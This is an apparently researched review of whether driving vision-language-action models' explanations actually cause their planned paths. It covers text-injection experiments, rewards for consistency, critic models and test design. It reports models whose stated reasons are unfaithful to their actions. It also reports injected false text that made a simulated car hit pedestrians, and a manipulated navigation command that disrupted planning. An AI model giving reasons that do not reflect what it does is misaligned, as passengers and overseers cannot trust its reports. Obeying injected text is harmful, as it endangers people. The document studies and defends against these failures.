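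On average, the driving VLAs were 6.8 points more accurate on questions about active objects than on questions about distractors, while the general-purpose models were 6.5 points more accurate on questions about distractors. Chembu and colleagues infer that training on driving makes models too likely to treat a conspicuous object as a cause. Such a model could wrongly attribute a slowdown to a parked car, and a passenger would probably accept the explanation.

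However, the questions are about what influenced a recorded human drive, not the model's own planner. A model could answer all of them correctly and still give false reasons for its own maneuvers. Across the 13 models, answer accuracy had little correlation with the error in their planned trajectories (about −0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so the result is less certain than the paper's phrase "statistically decoupled" suggests.

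The benchmark also includes 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, such as one in which the light is red instead of green. The researchers described the alteration in words and had each model plan a path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5's in 34.0%. WiseAD, another driving VLA, did best, changing its path meaningfully and in the right direction in 48.7%. The cameras still showed the original scene, so in the traffic light example the text described a red light while the images showed a green one. It is reasonable for a car to rely on its cameras over a conflicting description, even if doing so lowers its score on this test.

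### Five conflicting reasons at one green light

Chembu and colleagues examined this more closely in a single scene, in which a car accelerates straight ahead through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five texts in turn. One described a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, and another described the light turning red and the car braking immediately. The others called for fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the text determined the car's path, the five versions should have produced clearly different paths.

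Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed bunched together, even when the researchers removed both the camera images and the record of the car's motion. The paths of OpenREAD, another driving VLA, also stayed together when it had the images. They began to separate when the researchers hid the images, and separated further when the motion record was removed too.

Chembu and colleagues call the reasoning "ornamental." In their main text, they limit this to the tested models and the one scene, and the evidence supports no broader claim. They judged the spread from plotted paths and summarized it in words such as "no effect" and "some effect," so they might not have counted a shift of a few tens of centimeters as an effect.

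The result for Alpamayo 1.5 is also odd because the text had no effect on the path even when the images and motion record were hidden, leaving the text as the only information about the scene. The KAIST team did change the same model's path by editing its text. The injected text may never have reached the action expert in the experiment with hidden inputs. A test with a text known to affect the path could rule that out.

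### Text that moves the car

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found much stronger effects in *VLADriveBench*, where they tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator. Before changing any text, they removed each model's text and reinserted it unchanged. The planned paths stayed the same, apart from rounding noise of under 2 millimeters for ORION, so the procedure itself did not disturb the models.

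Judged only by how well its text matched its driving, ORION would look the most trustworthy. Its text and driving agreed on whether to speed up, hold speed or slow down in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the obstacle and its distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, the range was 13% to 100%. Much of Alpamayo's disagreement arose because the car braked early and was already crawling while the text still called for braking.

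The content of ORION's text was poor, though. In a manual check of 126 of its outputs, 14.3% contained contradictory statements, compared with less than 0.2% for the Alpamayo models. When ORION mentioned a red light less than ten meters away, it named the right color only 54% of the time.

ORION's driving did not depend on the meaning of its text either. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a text about a red light that required a stop, the car drove faster, at an average of 8.18 meters per second instead of 6.45. A text that ORION had written just before braking in an earlier run did slow the car, although it recommended keeping the speed. In a single plan, this text shortened the path by 0.44 meters over three seconds. Shuffling its words gave almost the same result (0.43 meters), and replacing them all with "depicts" nearly doubled the effect (0.85 meters).

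ORION's path therefore depends on features such as the text's length, but not on its meaning. The text and the driving agree because both depend on the same images. A passenger who saw the car nearly always do what the text described would have no way to tell that the text's meaning did not affect the path.

The meaning of a sentence did affect the path Alpamayo 1.5 planned. On an empty street, the sentence "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened a single planned path by 0.39 meters over two seconds. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 meters, and one about a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 meters.

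These distances are small, but they add up when the car follows the new plans. When the sentence about a stationary car was inserted at every step, the car was 2.1 meters behind its normal position after two seconds and 20.1 meters behind after 5.9 seconds. Each plan starts from the slower motion that the previous plan caused, so the motion record soon supports the false text.

On a second street, with no traffic, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials, and its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced that text with the sentence about a clear road, it completed the route every time, so the false text was probably a cause of the stops. The explanation "I stopped because of an animal" would have been faithful to the cause of the stop without being grounded in the scene.

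The same influence is dangerous when the text is wrong about a real obstacle. The car normally stopped for a pedestrian near the curb, but with "the road is clear" inserted, it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With the same false text, it hit a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four trials. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override the images only when the obstacle is not visually prominent, although four trials per condition are too few to establish how prominent it must be to prevent this.

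The researchers see a trade-off in these results. The text can explain the driving only if it controls the car, but then an error in the text can cause a crash. ORION was safe from its own false statements about red lights only because their meaning did not affect its path.

The researchers regard the Alpamayo effect sizes as upper bounds for real roads. The model was trained on real footage, and CARLA's artificial images probably weaken its vision, which gives the text more influence. This reservation does not apply to ORION, which was trained on CARLA images.

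### When the text and the path change together

Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA also report a close link between text and path in *Lost in Fog* (2026), but they changed the images instead of the text. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded clips, first with the original images and then with eight disturbances, including fog, darkness and sensor noise. The path moved by 4.1 meters on average when the explanation stayed the same and by 21.8 meters, or 5.3 times as far, when the explanation changed.

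Both distances come from a formula that treats all 64 points of the path as one long vector, so each is eight times the typical (root-mean-square) distance per point and is not an ADE. The typical gap was therefore about 0.5 meters when the explanation stayed the same and 2.7 meters when it changed. The ratio is the same either way, but the larger numbers would be misleading next to the KAIST results.

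If the text and the planned path change together, that does not show that the text changed the path. If fog hides a braking car ahead, the text may change from "slow down for the lead vehicle" to "the road ahead is clear," and the path may speed up because the planner can no longer detect that car in the images either. Both outputs would change even if neither affected the other. ORION shows that this can happen, since its text and driving agree even though the meaning of the text does not affect the driving.

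The explanation and the planned path don't always change together. In darkened images, 39.0% of the explanations changed, but the path's average error against the human driver's path rose by only 0.05 meters. Part of the reason is that an explanation counted as changed if even one word differed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj chose this strict rule because a small edit can reverse the meaning of a short sentence, but it also counts harmless rewording as a change.

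A further experiment limited Alpamayo-R1's reasoning text to a single token, in effect removing it. The model's error was 11.8% lower on average with the full text. The researchers acknowledge that the limit changes how much the model generates as well as whether it reasons, and they suggest comparing the full text with dummy text of the same length.

The KAIST study made a similar comparison. Deleting Alpamayo-R1's text moved its path 0.22 meters more than paraphrasing the text did, but replacing the text with dots of equal length moved the path only 0.03 meters more than paraphrasing. This suggests that Alpamayo-R1 benefits more from having some text in that position than from the reasons in it. The figures measure how far the path moved, not whether it got worse, so they cannot settle the question.

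In 302 of the clips, the car responds to a signal. A companion paper, *When and How Severely* (2026), reports that with undisturbed images, Alpamayo-R1's average error was 2.47 meters on these clips and 2.00 meters over all clips. Neither figure measures how often the model's explanation matched the maneuver at a signal.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the experiments on the models that more than one group tested.

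| Model | Study | What changed | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | Manalu and colleagues | Text | 799 recorded scenes | Changed content moved the path by at most 4.4% of the blanking response |
| ORION | Nguyen and colleagues | Text | Simulated streets | Text about a red light made the car faster |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Manalu and colleagues | Text | 349 recorded events | 2.2% to 14.9% of the blanking response |
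| Alpamayo-R1 | Nguyen and colleagues | Text | Simulated street | Text about obstacles shortened the path by 0.04 to 0.07 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Priyadershi and Frtunikj | Images | 1,996 recorded clips | Path moved 5.3 times as far when the explanation changed |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Manalu and colleagues | Text | 349 recorded events | 14.5% to 19.5% of the blanking response |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Nguyen and colleagues | Text | Simulated street | Text about obstacles shortened the path by 0.35 to 0.39 m |
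| Alpamayo 1.5 | Chembu and colleagues | Text | One recorded scene | No visible change |

Some of the conflict disappears when the results are separated by model. Both groups that edited ORION's text found that its meaning hardly mattered, and both found that Alpamayo 1.5 responded to meaning more than Alpamayo-R1 did. *Commit2Drive* (2026) summarizes such audits by stating that the reasoning is often ungrounded or only weakly coupled to the trajectory. That describes ORION well but omits the difference between the two Alpamayo releases. The range of models is also narrow. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) calls the Alpamayo family the common testbed for this research, so findings about "driving VLAs" are often based on Alpamayo models.

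*Alpamayo-R1* describes training with a reward for agreement between text and path. The KAIST and Uber researchers both report that the R1 checkpoint NVIDIA released did not have this training, while Alpamayo 1.5 did. Experiments on the released R1 are therefore weak evidence about the model in NVIDIA's paper, even though the two share a name.

Nguyen and colleagues credit the reward for Alpamayo 1.5's stronger response, but they also write that the newer model has a better language model and more training data. If that is correct, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. Manalu and colleagues, however, write that the two releases differ only in the later training. The size of the difference in response is also uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues put it at three to five times, but their own averages give six to eight times for the sentences about obstacles and less than two for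 the sentence about a clear road.

For Alpamayo 1.5, the three groups edited the text of the same release but got different results. The KAIST and Uber results conflict less than they seem to. One is an average over single plans in varied real scenes, while the other includes the accumulated effect of repeating a false sentence for six seconds with artificial images as input. A shift of half a meter per plan could fit both. The CausalDriveBench result remains the outlier, and it is the weakest evidence of the three because it comes from one scene with no measured distances.

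None of these experiments gives results for the case of the car at the light. The KAIST recordings probably include red lights, but the results do not list them separately. The Uber team inserted its text about a red light only into ORION. It is still unknown how often Alpamayo 1.5 would drive through a real red light if its text called the light green.

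## Training and design that tie the reason to the action

Developers can try to make a driving model's text and path agree by cleaning the training labels, rewarding agreement, or making the path depend on the stated maneuver. They can also read the reason from the planner's records instead of asking a language model for it. Most of these remedies change the model itself, whereas the background facts that Jang and colleagues tried changed only its input.

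### Labels that match the recorded drive

A model can learn to contradict itself from its training text. *Commit2Drive* found that in the labels used to train MindDrive, an earlier driving VLA, the speed decision matched what the car did over the next three seconds in only 40.0% of frames. A model that reproduced both the labels and the driving perfectly would contradict itself in the other 60%.

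NVIDIA tried to prevent this with a closed list of maneuvers. For *Alpamayo-R1*, a labeler chooses at most one of seven speed decisions and one of eight sideways decisions, then writes a sentence that links the choice to its causes. For the car at the light, the speed decision is "stop for static constraints," which covers red lights and stop lines, and the cause is the color of the signal. A second annotator checks each human-written label, and auditors review 10% to 20% of them again.

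GPT-5 then answered true-or-false questions about 2,000 labeled samples, and its answers agreed with human evaluation 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured labels scored more than twice as high as free-form text for cause and effect. Models such as GPT-5 also wrote most of the labels, which weakens the result.

*Commit2Drive* derives the decision from the recorded path with a fixed rule. The rule compares the car's current speed with its mean speed over the last half second of a three-second path:

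- "stop" if the later speed is below 0.5 m/s
- "slow" if it is more than 1 m/s below the current speed
- "accelerate" if it is more than 1 m/s above the current speed
- "keep" in all other cases

The car braking from 10 m/s at a steady 2 m/s² averages 4.5 m/s in that half second, so the label is "slow," with that speed as its target. The label changes to "stop" about two seconds later, when the car is 9 meters from the line.

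A label derived from a path can't contradict that path. Even so, a language model that reviewed a sample flagged 26.7% of the new decision sentences as contradicting the car's motion, compared with 62.5% of the old ones. Some of these flags must be mistakes or differences over wording, such as whether a car that loses 0.9 m/s is keeping its speed. This is a reason for caution about the other remedies, which often rely on a language model as the judge.

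Clean labels also give the planner no reason to use the text. The previous section described this as a suspicion, and *Commit2Drive* proves a version of it. Let $P(x, c)$ be a planner that receives a scene $x$ and a stated decision $c$. In recorded driving, each scene comes with one path, and therefore with one decision, $c^e(x)$. For any planner $P$, define a second one that ignores the decision it receives:

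$$P'(x, c) = P(x, c^e(x))$$

This planner infers the recorded driver's decision from the scene. During training the stated decision is always $c^e(x)$, so the two planners produce identical paths with the same error, and training on recorded drives can't favor the planner that uses the text. It also never tests what the planner would do at the same red light if the stated decision were "keep."

The proof doesn't show that a real network will ignore the text. Working out the decision from images is hard, and using the text may be easier. But the training doesn't require the network to use the text.

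### A reward for agreement

After training the model on labels, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Alpamayo-R1* combines three rewards. The first is a large reasoning model's grade for the quality of the text, the second measures whether the text and the trajectory agree, and the third measures the quality of the trajectory.

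To score agreement, a program has to identify the maneuver described in the text and the one in the planned trajectory. NVIDIA's labeling software already includes rules that classify motion at each tenth of a second, for example as "gentle decelerate" or "stop." With a simple check like this, "stop for the red light" would receive the reward if the planned speed falls to zero, but not if the car continues at 10 m/s. "Stop for the cyclist" would also receive the reward when the car stops, even if there were no cyclist, because the maneuver is the same. Only the grade for text quality could penalize the false reason.

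According to the paper's abstract, reinforcement learning improved reason-action consistency by 37% and reasoning quality by 45%. The 37% figure does not show how many contradictions remained, because it could describe a rise in agreement from 50% to 68.5% or from 70% to 96%.

The gain also applies only to the model in the paper. Developers who download the released R1 checkpoint get a model trained on the causal labels, but apparently without the reward for agreement.

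During training, the language model writes the trajectory as 128 tokens, partly because this format makes reinforcement learning easier, according to the paper. In the car, a separate action expert produces the trajectory. Any agreement between the stated reason and the trajectory that the model learned with the tokens must carry over to the action expert before it affects the driving.

### Better driving without better reasons

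*Alpamayo-R1* reports that its reasoning model plans up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that outputs only trajectories. Under the definitions in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), this reasoning would be functional because it improves the driving, but reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

The researchers looked for a connection between the texts and path error in 200 scenes. For each scene, an annotator saw the camera image and two texts, one from an Alpamayo checkpoint before reinforcement learning and one from a checkpoint after it. The annotator judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each one fitted the scene. The researchers also recorded which checkpoint had the smaller path error, both sideways and along the road.

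If the driving had improved because the reasons improved, the later checkpoint should have outperformed the earlier one mainly in scenes where its text was better. The sideways error did fall most reliably in those scenes, but it also fell where the texts were equally good and neither fitted the image, and where the earlier checkpoint had the better text. The error along the road, which matters most when stopping at a light, fell about equally with grounded and ungrounded text, as long as the two checkpoints' texts were similar.

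Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, and 200 scenes split into several groups are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. The annotator judged only whether the text matched the image. Because a path can depend on a false sentence, the comparison doesn't show whether either checkpoint used its text.

### Five checks between the image and the path

Rewarding a model for matching maneuvers tests only the last step of its reasoning. Foutter and colleagues have their model write a scene description, a justification and a maneuver before it plans the path, and they check five pairs. The table applies these checks to the red light.

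| Check | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Image and description | The image shows red, and the text is "the light is red" | The text is "the light is green" |
| Description and justification | "The light is red," so "the car must stop before the line" | "The light is red," so "the way is clear" |
| Justification and maneuver | "The car must stop before the line," so "stop" | "The car must stop before the line," so "keep speed" |
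| Maneuver and path | "Stop," and the path comes to a halt | "Stop," and the path continues through the junction |
| Justification and path | The path halts before the line | The path halts two meters past the line |

The last check catches errors that the fourth misses. For example, a car that halts two meters past the line has performed the "stop" maneuver but has not done what the justification requires.

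Each check $R(u,v)$ is 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the score for the whole output is the product of the five:

$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

A single failure makes the product zero.

The researchers prove that a faithful model always scores 1. Their strict standard of faithfulness requires each step to depend only on the step before it, and the path only on the maneuver. If someone changes the maneuver from "keep lane" to "turn right," the path must turn right, and the image must not be able to restore the original path without going through the maneuver. In such a model, the description comes from the image, the justification from the description, and so on, so each step fits its source. The justification can affect the path only through the maneuver, so the justification and path must also fit. All five checks therefore equal 1, and so does their product.

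A consistent explanation can still be unfaithful. If the planner brakes because of a van, an explanation that reasons consistently from "the light is red" to "stop" still passes every check. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this and describe consistency as a filter that removes some unfaithful outputs but does not certify that the rest are faithful.

The proof of necessity also assumes that a step that depends on the previous one follows sensibly from it. A planner that accelerated whenever the text was "stop" would depend entirely on the text, but it would fail the fourth check. In the earlier example of low sun on the lens, "the light is red" is faithful to the cause of the stop but fails the first check. A failed check therefore shows that something went wrong between the image and the path, but the text may still be a faithful account of the mistake.

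### A critic that grades every step

To use the checks as a reward, Foutter and colleagues needed a program that could grade many outputs quickly. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples, including some with deliberately inserted contradictions, and trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on the labels. Four people independently labeled 100 of the examples, and Gemini matched their majority verdict 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. On 250 held-out examples, Pinocchio's accuracy, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases, was 94% for the check comparing the justification with the maneuver, but only 81% and 78% for the two checks that involve the scene description.

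During reinforcement learning, the model earns a higher reward for a smaller path error and for outputs that the critic considers consistent:

$$r = -\text{ADE} + \sum_{(u,v)} \log c(u,v)$$

Here $c(u,v)$ is the critic's estimated probability that a pair is consistent. A further term rewards the correct format. If the critic gives all five pairs 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If it lowers one of them to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.72. One clear contradiction therefore lowers the reward as much as 2.2 meters of path error does.

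The team trained on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States, tested on about 20,000 from Germany, and used Gemini to judge consistency. The table shows the model's results before reinforcement learning and after training with four kinds of reward.

| Reward | ADE | Consistent overall | Description fits image | Path fits maneuver | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
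| Path error only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Path error and swapped texts | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Similarity to the reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

The paper's main reported gains of 4% and 18% are percentage points, from 57.5% and 43.4%, respectively, to 61.4%. But the path error was about 16 centimeters larger than with a reward for the path alone. Pinocchio was better at making the path follow the text, while the reward for similarity to the reference reasoning was better at making the text fit the scene, probably because Pinocchio is least accurate at judging that fit. With either reward, more than a third of the outputs still failed.

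The size of the gain is also uncertain because Gemini both labeled the critic's training data and evaluated the results. A model rewarded by that critic could learn Gemini's mistakes and then be rated consistent for repeating them.

A test on altered images gives some further evidence. The team used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 German scenes. Gemini again judged the outputs, and an output counted as a full success only if the text and the path both responded to the hazard and the response matched the stated reason. The Pinocchio-trained model succeeded in 7.6% of the scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes compared with three.

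### A stated maneuver that the planner has to carry out

*Commit2Drive* changes what the planner receives and the examples it learns from. The language model part of the system states a decision (stop, slow, keep or accelerate) and a target speed or stopping distance. The planner, which plans the path, receives the decision and target as a short code. This code contains nothing else from the language model, so it can't carry hidden information about the scene. The planner still receives its own information from the images.

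To make the planner use the code, the developers added paths that nobody had driven. They kept the recorded route, changed the speed along it to fit each of the other decisions, and discarded versions that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. The training frames had 2.67 permitted decisions on average. The added paths remove the loophole in the proof because a planner that ignores the decision can't reproduce two different paths for the same scene.

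At the red light, the model goes through these steps:

1. Its perception software detects the signal, and a template turns the result into the sentence "Traffic light: red, affects ego," where "ego" means the car itself.
2. This rules out "keep" and "accelerate."
3. The model chooses between "stop" and "slow" and sets a target, for example slowing to 4.5 m/s.
4. The planner computes a path that should reach that speed in three seconds.

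In simulated driving on ten routes, the stated decision differed from the planned path on 1.8% of frames, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive. But MindDrive's most common conflict in the wider tests was fairly mild, with text stating that the car would maintain its speed while the path accelerated. When the researchers counted only disagreements about whether the car would slow or stop at all, which is what matters at a red light, the figure was 0.8%, compared with 18.8% for MindDrive.

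The researchers also forced each model to make a particular decision and checked whether its path followed. *Commit2Drive*'s path followed the decision on at least 99% of frames, and MindDrive's on 27% to 30%. This test is better evidence of whether the decision affects the path than agreement between the two, because the scene stayed the same while the decision changed.

The method ties the path to the maneuver but not to the reason for it. The planner receives "slow to 4.5 m/s" whether the cause is the light or a van. If the model added "because a cyclist is crossing," the planned path would be the same. The red light has a traceable effect, since it rules out two of the four decisions, but that doesn't explain why the model then chose "slow" over "stop."

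The car also may not do what it has just stated. It replans many times before completing its first plan, and a later decision can replace an earlier one. Its stated decision differed from the motion that followed on 52.4% of frames. For SimLingo, another driving VLA, the figure was 19.4% on the same routes, even though its text and its plan disagreed on 59.6% of frames. A passenger watching the road would probably find SimLingo's statements more accurate, despite their weaker connection to its plan.

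### Text and path filled in together

The model in *dVLM-AD* starts with a form that has blanks for the objects in the scene, an explanation, the maneuver and the path. It fills the blanks over several passes, and each part can influence the others. Most language models write from left to right, so a path can't influence the reasoning that comes before it.

In one published example with a vehicle and a traffic light ahead, *dVLM-AD* and a conventional model trained on the same data both wrote "slow down." But the conventional model's path would have sped the car up, with the distance between successive points growing from 1.2 to 4.7 meters. *dVLM-AD*'s path stopped after 1.34 meters.

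The table shows the share of cases in which each model's path matched its stated maneuver, as judged by a fixed rule. Easy cases such as "keep lane" get less weight in the score.

| Test data | Maneuver | Conventional model | *dVLM-AD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Speed | 85.3% | 87.1% |
| nuScenes | Direction | 85.7% | 88.5% |
| WOD-E2E | Speed | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| WOD-E2E | Direction | 85.9% | 85.7% |

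The large gain is in speed decisions on WOD-E2E, which contains more unusual situations. This gain is relevant because stopping at a light is a speed decision, but the weighted score is still about a quarter below the maximum. The two models also start from different pretrained language models, so the writing method may not account for the whole difference.

The form can also introduce errors. In an early version, the blank for the direction had room for five tokens, and the model wrote "right lane change," the longest option, in 43% of cases because that option filled the space. Letting the model shorten a blank fixed this. The form also makes the model harder to disrupt. When a manipulated navigation command told the models to keep writing reasons until no room was left for a path, agreement fell from 71.5% to 40.7% in the conventional model and from 80.1% to 76.6% in *dVLM-AD*.

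*dVLM-AD* also reports that its explanations and its list of objects agree in about 98% of cases. But the model generates the list too, so the two can agree when both are wrong, as when the model lists a red light that isn't there and then gives it as the reason for stopping.

A model that fills in the reason, maneuver and path together is less likely to output "stop" at a red light alongside a path that drives on. But it is harder to establish whether the reason shaped the path, because the path may settle first and the model may then fill in a maneuver and reason that suit it. Alpamayo-R1 at least finishes the text before it generates the path.

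### Reading the reason from the planner's record

A car built from separate programs can produce explanations without a language model. Suppose its planner calculates how far the car may travel under each constraint and obeys the shortest distance. At the moment of braking, it records:

| Constraint | Recorded state | Permitted distance |
|---|---|---|
| Signal for this lane | Red | 25 m |
| Vehicle ahead | Stationary | 18 m |

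A fixed rule selects the constraint with the shortest distance and inserts it into a template to produce "I stopped because a vehicle was waiting ahead." If the van weren't there, the same rule would produce "I stopped because the light was red." If a passenger asks about the stop twice in different words, both questions retrieve the same record, so the answers can't contradict each other. The explanation is faithful as long as the rule reads the values that the planner used.

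An explanation built from a template can still be ungrounded, because the template repeats any error in the perception software's record. A short explanation can also omit something important. For example, the car in the table would have stopped for the light even without the van. The template could list every constraint that required a stop, but a developer has to decide this in advance.

*Commit2Drive* suggests how much accuracy a developer might gain by reading the perception software's output instead of asking a language model. It compares the two inside ORION, one of the models from the previous section. On imminent hazards, the language part was right 87.0% of the time and the perception part 95.5%. On red lights, they were almost equal (95.5% and 95.7%), so reading the perception output may do little to correct mistakes about a light's color. The main advantage of reading it is that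 the answer doesn't depend on the wording of the question.

A single network that maps images directly to a path may have no value for "permitted distance" that a template could report. Letting fixed rules make some of the decisions partly solves this problem. *Commit2Drive* added one rule for red lights and one for imminent collisions. On the ten test routes, these rules made the decision in 28.1% of steps, and the planned path followed it in 7,372 of 7,375 cases. The driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, fell from 53.09 to 51.57. For those steps, the car could log which rule caused the braking and what triggered it. In the remaining steps, a neural network made the decision, and its reason stayed hidden.

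### Acting on reasons or writing matching ones

Rewarding a model when its explanation agrees with its planned path can change either the path or the explanation. Suppose a model writes "stop for the red light" but plans to drive on. Training can change the path to fit the text, or change the text to "continue through the junction," and both changes earn the same reward. Adding a reward for good driving would favor the stop. Even then, the planner could learn to stop from the image while the language part learns to predict what the planner will do, so that the text matches the path without influencing it.

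Some results fit this second possibility. When Foutter and colleagues rewarded only the accuracy of the path, overall consistency rose from 27.7% to 43.4%. As the path gets closer to a good driver's, it will match a sensible sentence more often whether or not the planner uses the sentence. Consistency was hardly higher (43.9%) with their reward that swaps texts to test whether the text affects the path.

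*Commit2Drive* gives the clearest evidence that a stated decision can agree with the car's path without reliably controlling it. In one version, the researchers removed the added paths and trained the planner only on the recorded driver's decisions. The stated decision and the path still agreed in 75% of frames in closed-loop driving. But when the researchers forced different decisions on the planner in a separate test on recorded scenes, the path followed all of them in only 32.4% of frames, compared with 99.0% for the full method. Someone who measured only agreement would have greatly overestimated how much the decision controlled the path.

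Rewarding agreement may still teach a model to use its text to some extent, which could be why Alpamayo 1.5 responds more strongly to edited text than the released R1 does. Training the planner on the same scene with different decisions, each paired with its own path, is more reliable. *Commit2Drive* does this, then freezes the planner before reinforcement learning. The frozen planner can't learn to ignore the decisions it receives, so the decision-making part can earn a better reward only by stating decisions that lead to better driving.

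None of these projects has done the same for reasons. That would require pairs of scenes in which only the stated cause changes and the correct path changes with it. For example, a car that stops for a van should move off when the van does, while a car that stops for a red light should wait for green. A planner trained on such pairs would have to distinguish "because of the van" from "because of the light," even though the car starts braking the same way in both cases.

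A tighter link between reason and action also makes mistakes in the text more dangerous, as Alpamayo 1.5's simulated collisions with pedestrians showed. *Commit2Drive* reduces this risk by ruling out "keep" and "accelerate" when its perception software reports a red light. If the software misses the light, both decisions remain available, and a planner that follows 99% of its instructions will probably carry out either one.

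## Testing and monitoring explanations for contradictions

Before release, a developer can use recordings in which the color of the traffic light is known, ask the same question in many ways, and change the light's color. On the road, a runtime monitor receives only one explanation and one trajectory at a time, with a new pair every tenth of a second.

### A test built around one red light

The test starts with a recording of the car stopping at a red light, at a junction with only one traffic light. Every question is about the same moment of the stop, so a later change in the light can't justify a different answer. The developer then varies one thing at a time.

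| Condition | What changes | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Nothing; the same question goes in ten times | Give the same reason each time |
| Paraphrases | Seven rewordings, such as "Can you tell me why we stopped?" | Still give the red light as the reason |
| Negation | "Is it true that the light was not red?" | Answer no |
| Changed light | The lamp is green in every frame, and the system plans and explains again | Drive on, without mentioning a red light |
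| Repainted light | The editing tool repaints the lamp in its original red | Behave as with the original images |
| Blank images | The cameras show nothing | Report that it can't tell |

Most of these conditions have precedents. The eight wordings follow the pattern of *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. Gangisetty and colleagues gave each question two paraphrases and one negation, repeated it with a blank image, and rendered 24 clear scenes in fog, rain and snow. Changing the lamp requires the kind of image editing that the KAIST team used to erase objects. Repainting the lamp tests whether the editing itself disturbs the system.

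The paraphrases also serve as a control, as in the KAIST team's text edits. If the stated reason changes in 35% of scenes when the lamp turns green, but also in 30% when only the wording changes, most of the effect may be instability. The opposite failure is a system that always answers "because the light is red," which passes every paraphrase test but is wrong when the lamp is green.

The repeats show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling alone. *Language2Drive* found that SimLingo's success varied with the wording in 9 of the 15 cases it completed at least once, and that another driving model, LMDrive, varied in 3 of 17, but the paper had no such check. Chang and colleagues separate the effect of wording from that of sampling with a flip rate, the probability that reordering the answer options changes the model's most probable answer. The same measure works equally well for rewordings.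 If the original question yields "red" ten times out of ten, and one of the seven rewordings yields "green" seven times out of ten, the flip rate is 1/7. A system that answers "red" seven times and "green" three times under every wording has a flip rate of zero, because its contradictions come only from sampling.

### What to count and who judges

Contradictions should be counted by scene, with a scene failing if any two answers about the same images can't both be true. Counting pairs of answers would be misleading, because eight answers form 28 pairs, and a single "green" among seven "reds" makes 7 of them contradictory. The count by scene also depends on the number of wordings. If each of eight wordings independently produced a wrong color 1% of the time, 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, of scenes would contain at least one wrong color. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number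 of wordings and repeats used.

In practice, errors tend to occur together. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, a rewording led to the same outcome as the original question in 93.9% of cases on average. If the seven rewordings had failed independently, all eight wordings would have agreed in about 64% of cases (0.939⁷), but they agreed in 81.7%. The disagreements were concentrated in some images, so a developer learns more by testing a new scene than by adding a ninth wording.

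Answers that contradict only the scene, such as "red" when the lamp is green, also belong in a separate column, as do unusable answers, which contradict nothing. Gangisetty and colleagues left unclear replies out of their accuracy figures, which is reasonable for comparing models. In a release test, though, leaving them out would reward a system for giving unclear replies to difficult wordings.

Tests with yes/no questions need a balance of questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no. On the weather questions in that study, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL had almost the same accuracy (75.8% and 76.2%). But InternVL3 was 18.4 points more accurate when the correct answer was yes than when it was no, while Qwen2.5-VL was 6.2 points less accurate. If the correct answer had usually been yes, InternVL3 would have looked much better.

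A program can judge most answers by finding the color in the text and comparing it with the recorded one. Gangisetty and colleagues derived all their labels this way, by applying fixed rules to existing annotations. Answers that name no color, such as "I had to wait for the junction to clear", need human judges. Two people should judge each of these answers separately, without knowing which wording or which version of the images produced it, and the developer should publish how often they agreed.

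### What zero contradictions can show

Suppose the system passes the test in every scene. Let $p$ be the share of all comparable scenes in which it would fail. The probability that $n$ independent scenes contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

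| Scenes without a contradiction | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

To claim fewer than one contradiction in 10,000 scenes, a developer needs to test about 30,000 scenes and find none. Testing each scene with eight wordings of a question, repeated ten times each, produces 2.4 million answers. At half a second per answer, one copy of the model would take about two weeks to generate them, which is feasible, but people could not read them all.

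The same rule is common in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who collect evidence on the harms of treatments, gives it for samples of more than 30 patients. The guide also recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, which matters just as much for explanations. If the judging program detects only half of the contradictions, the bound doubles to 6/n, and supporting the same claim takes 60,000 scenes.

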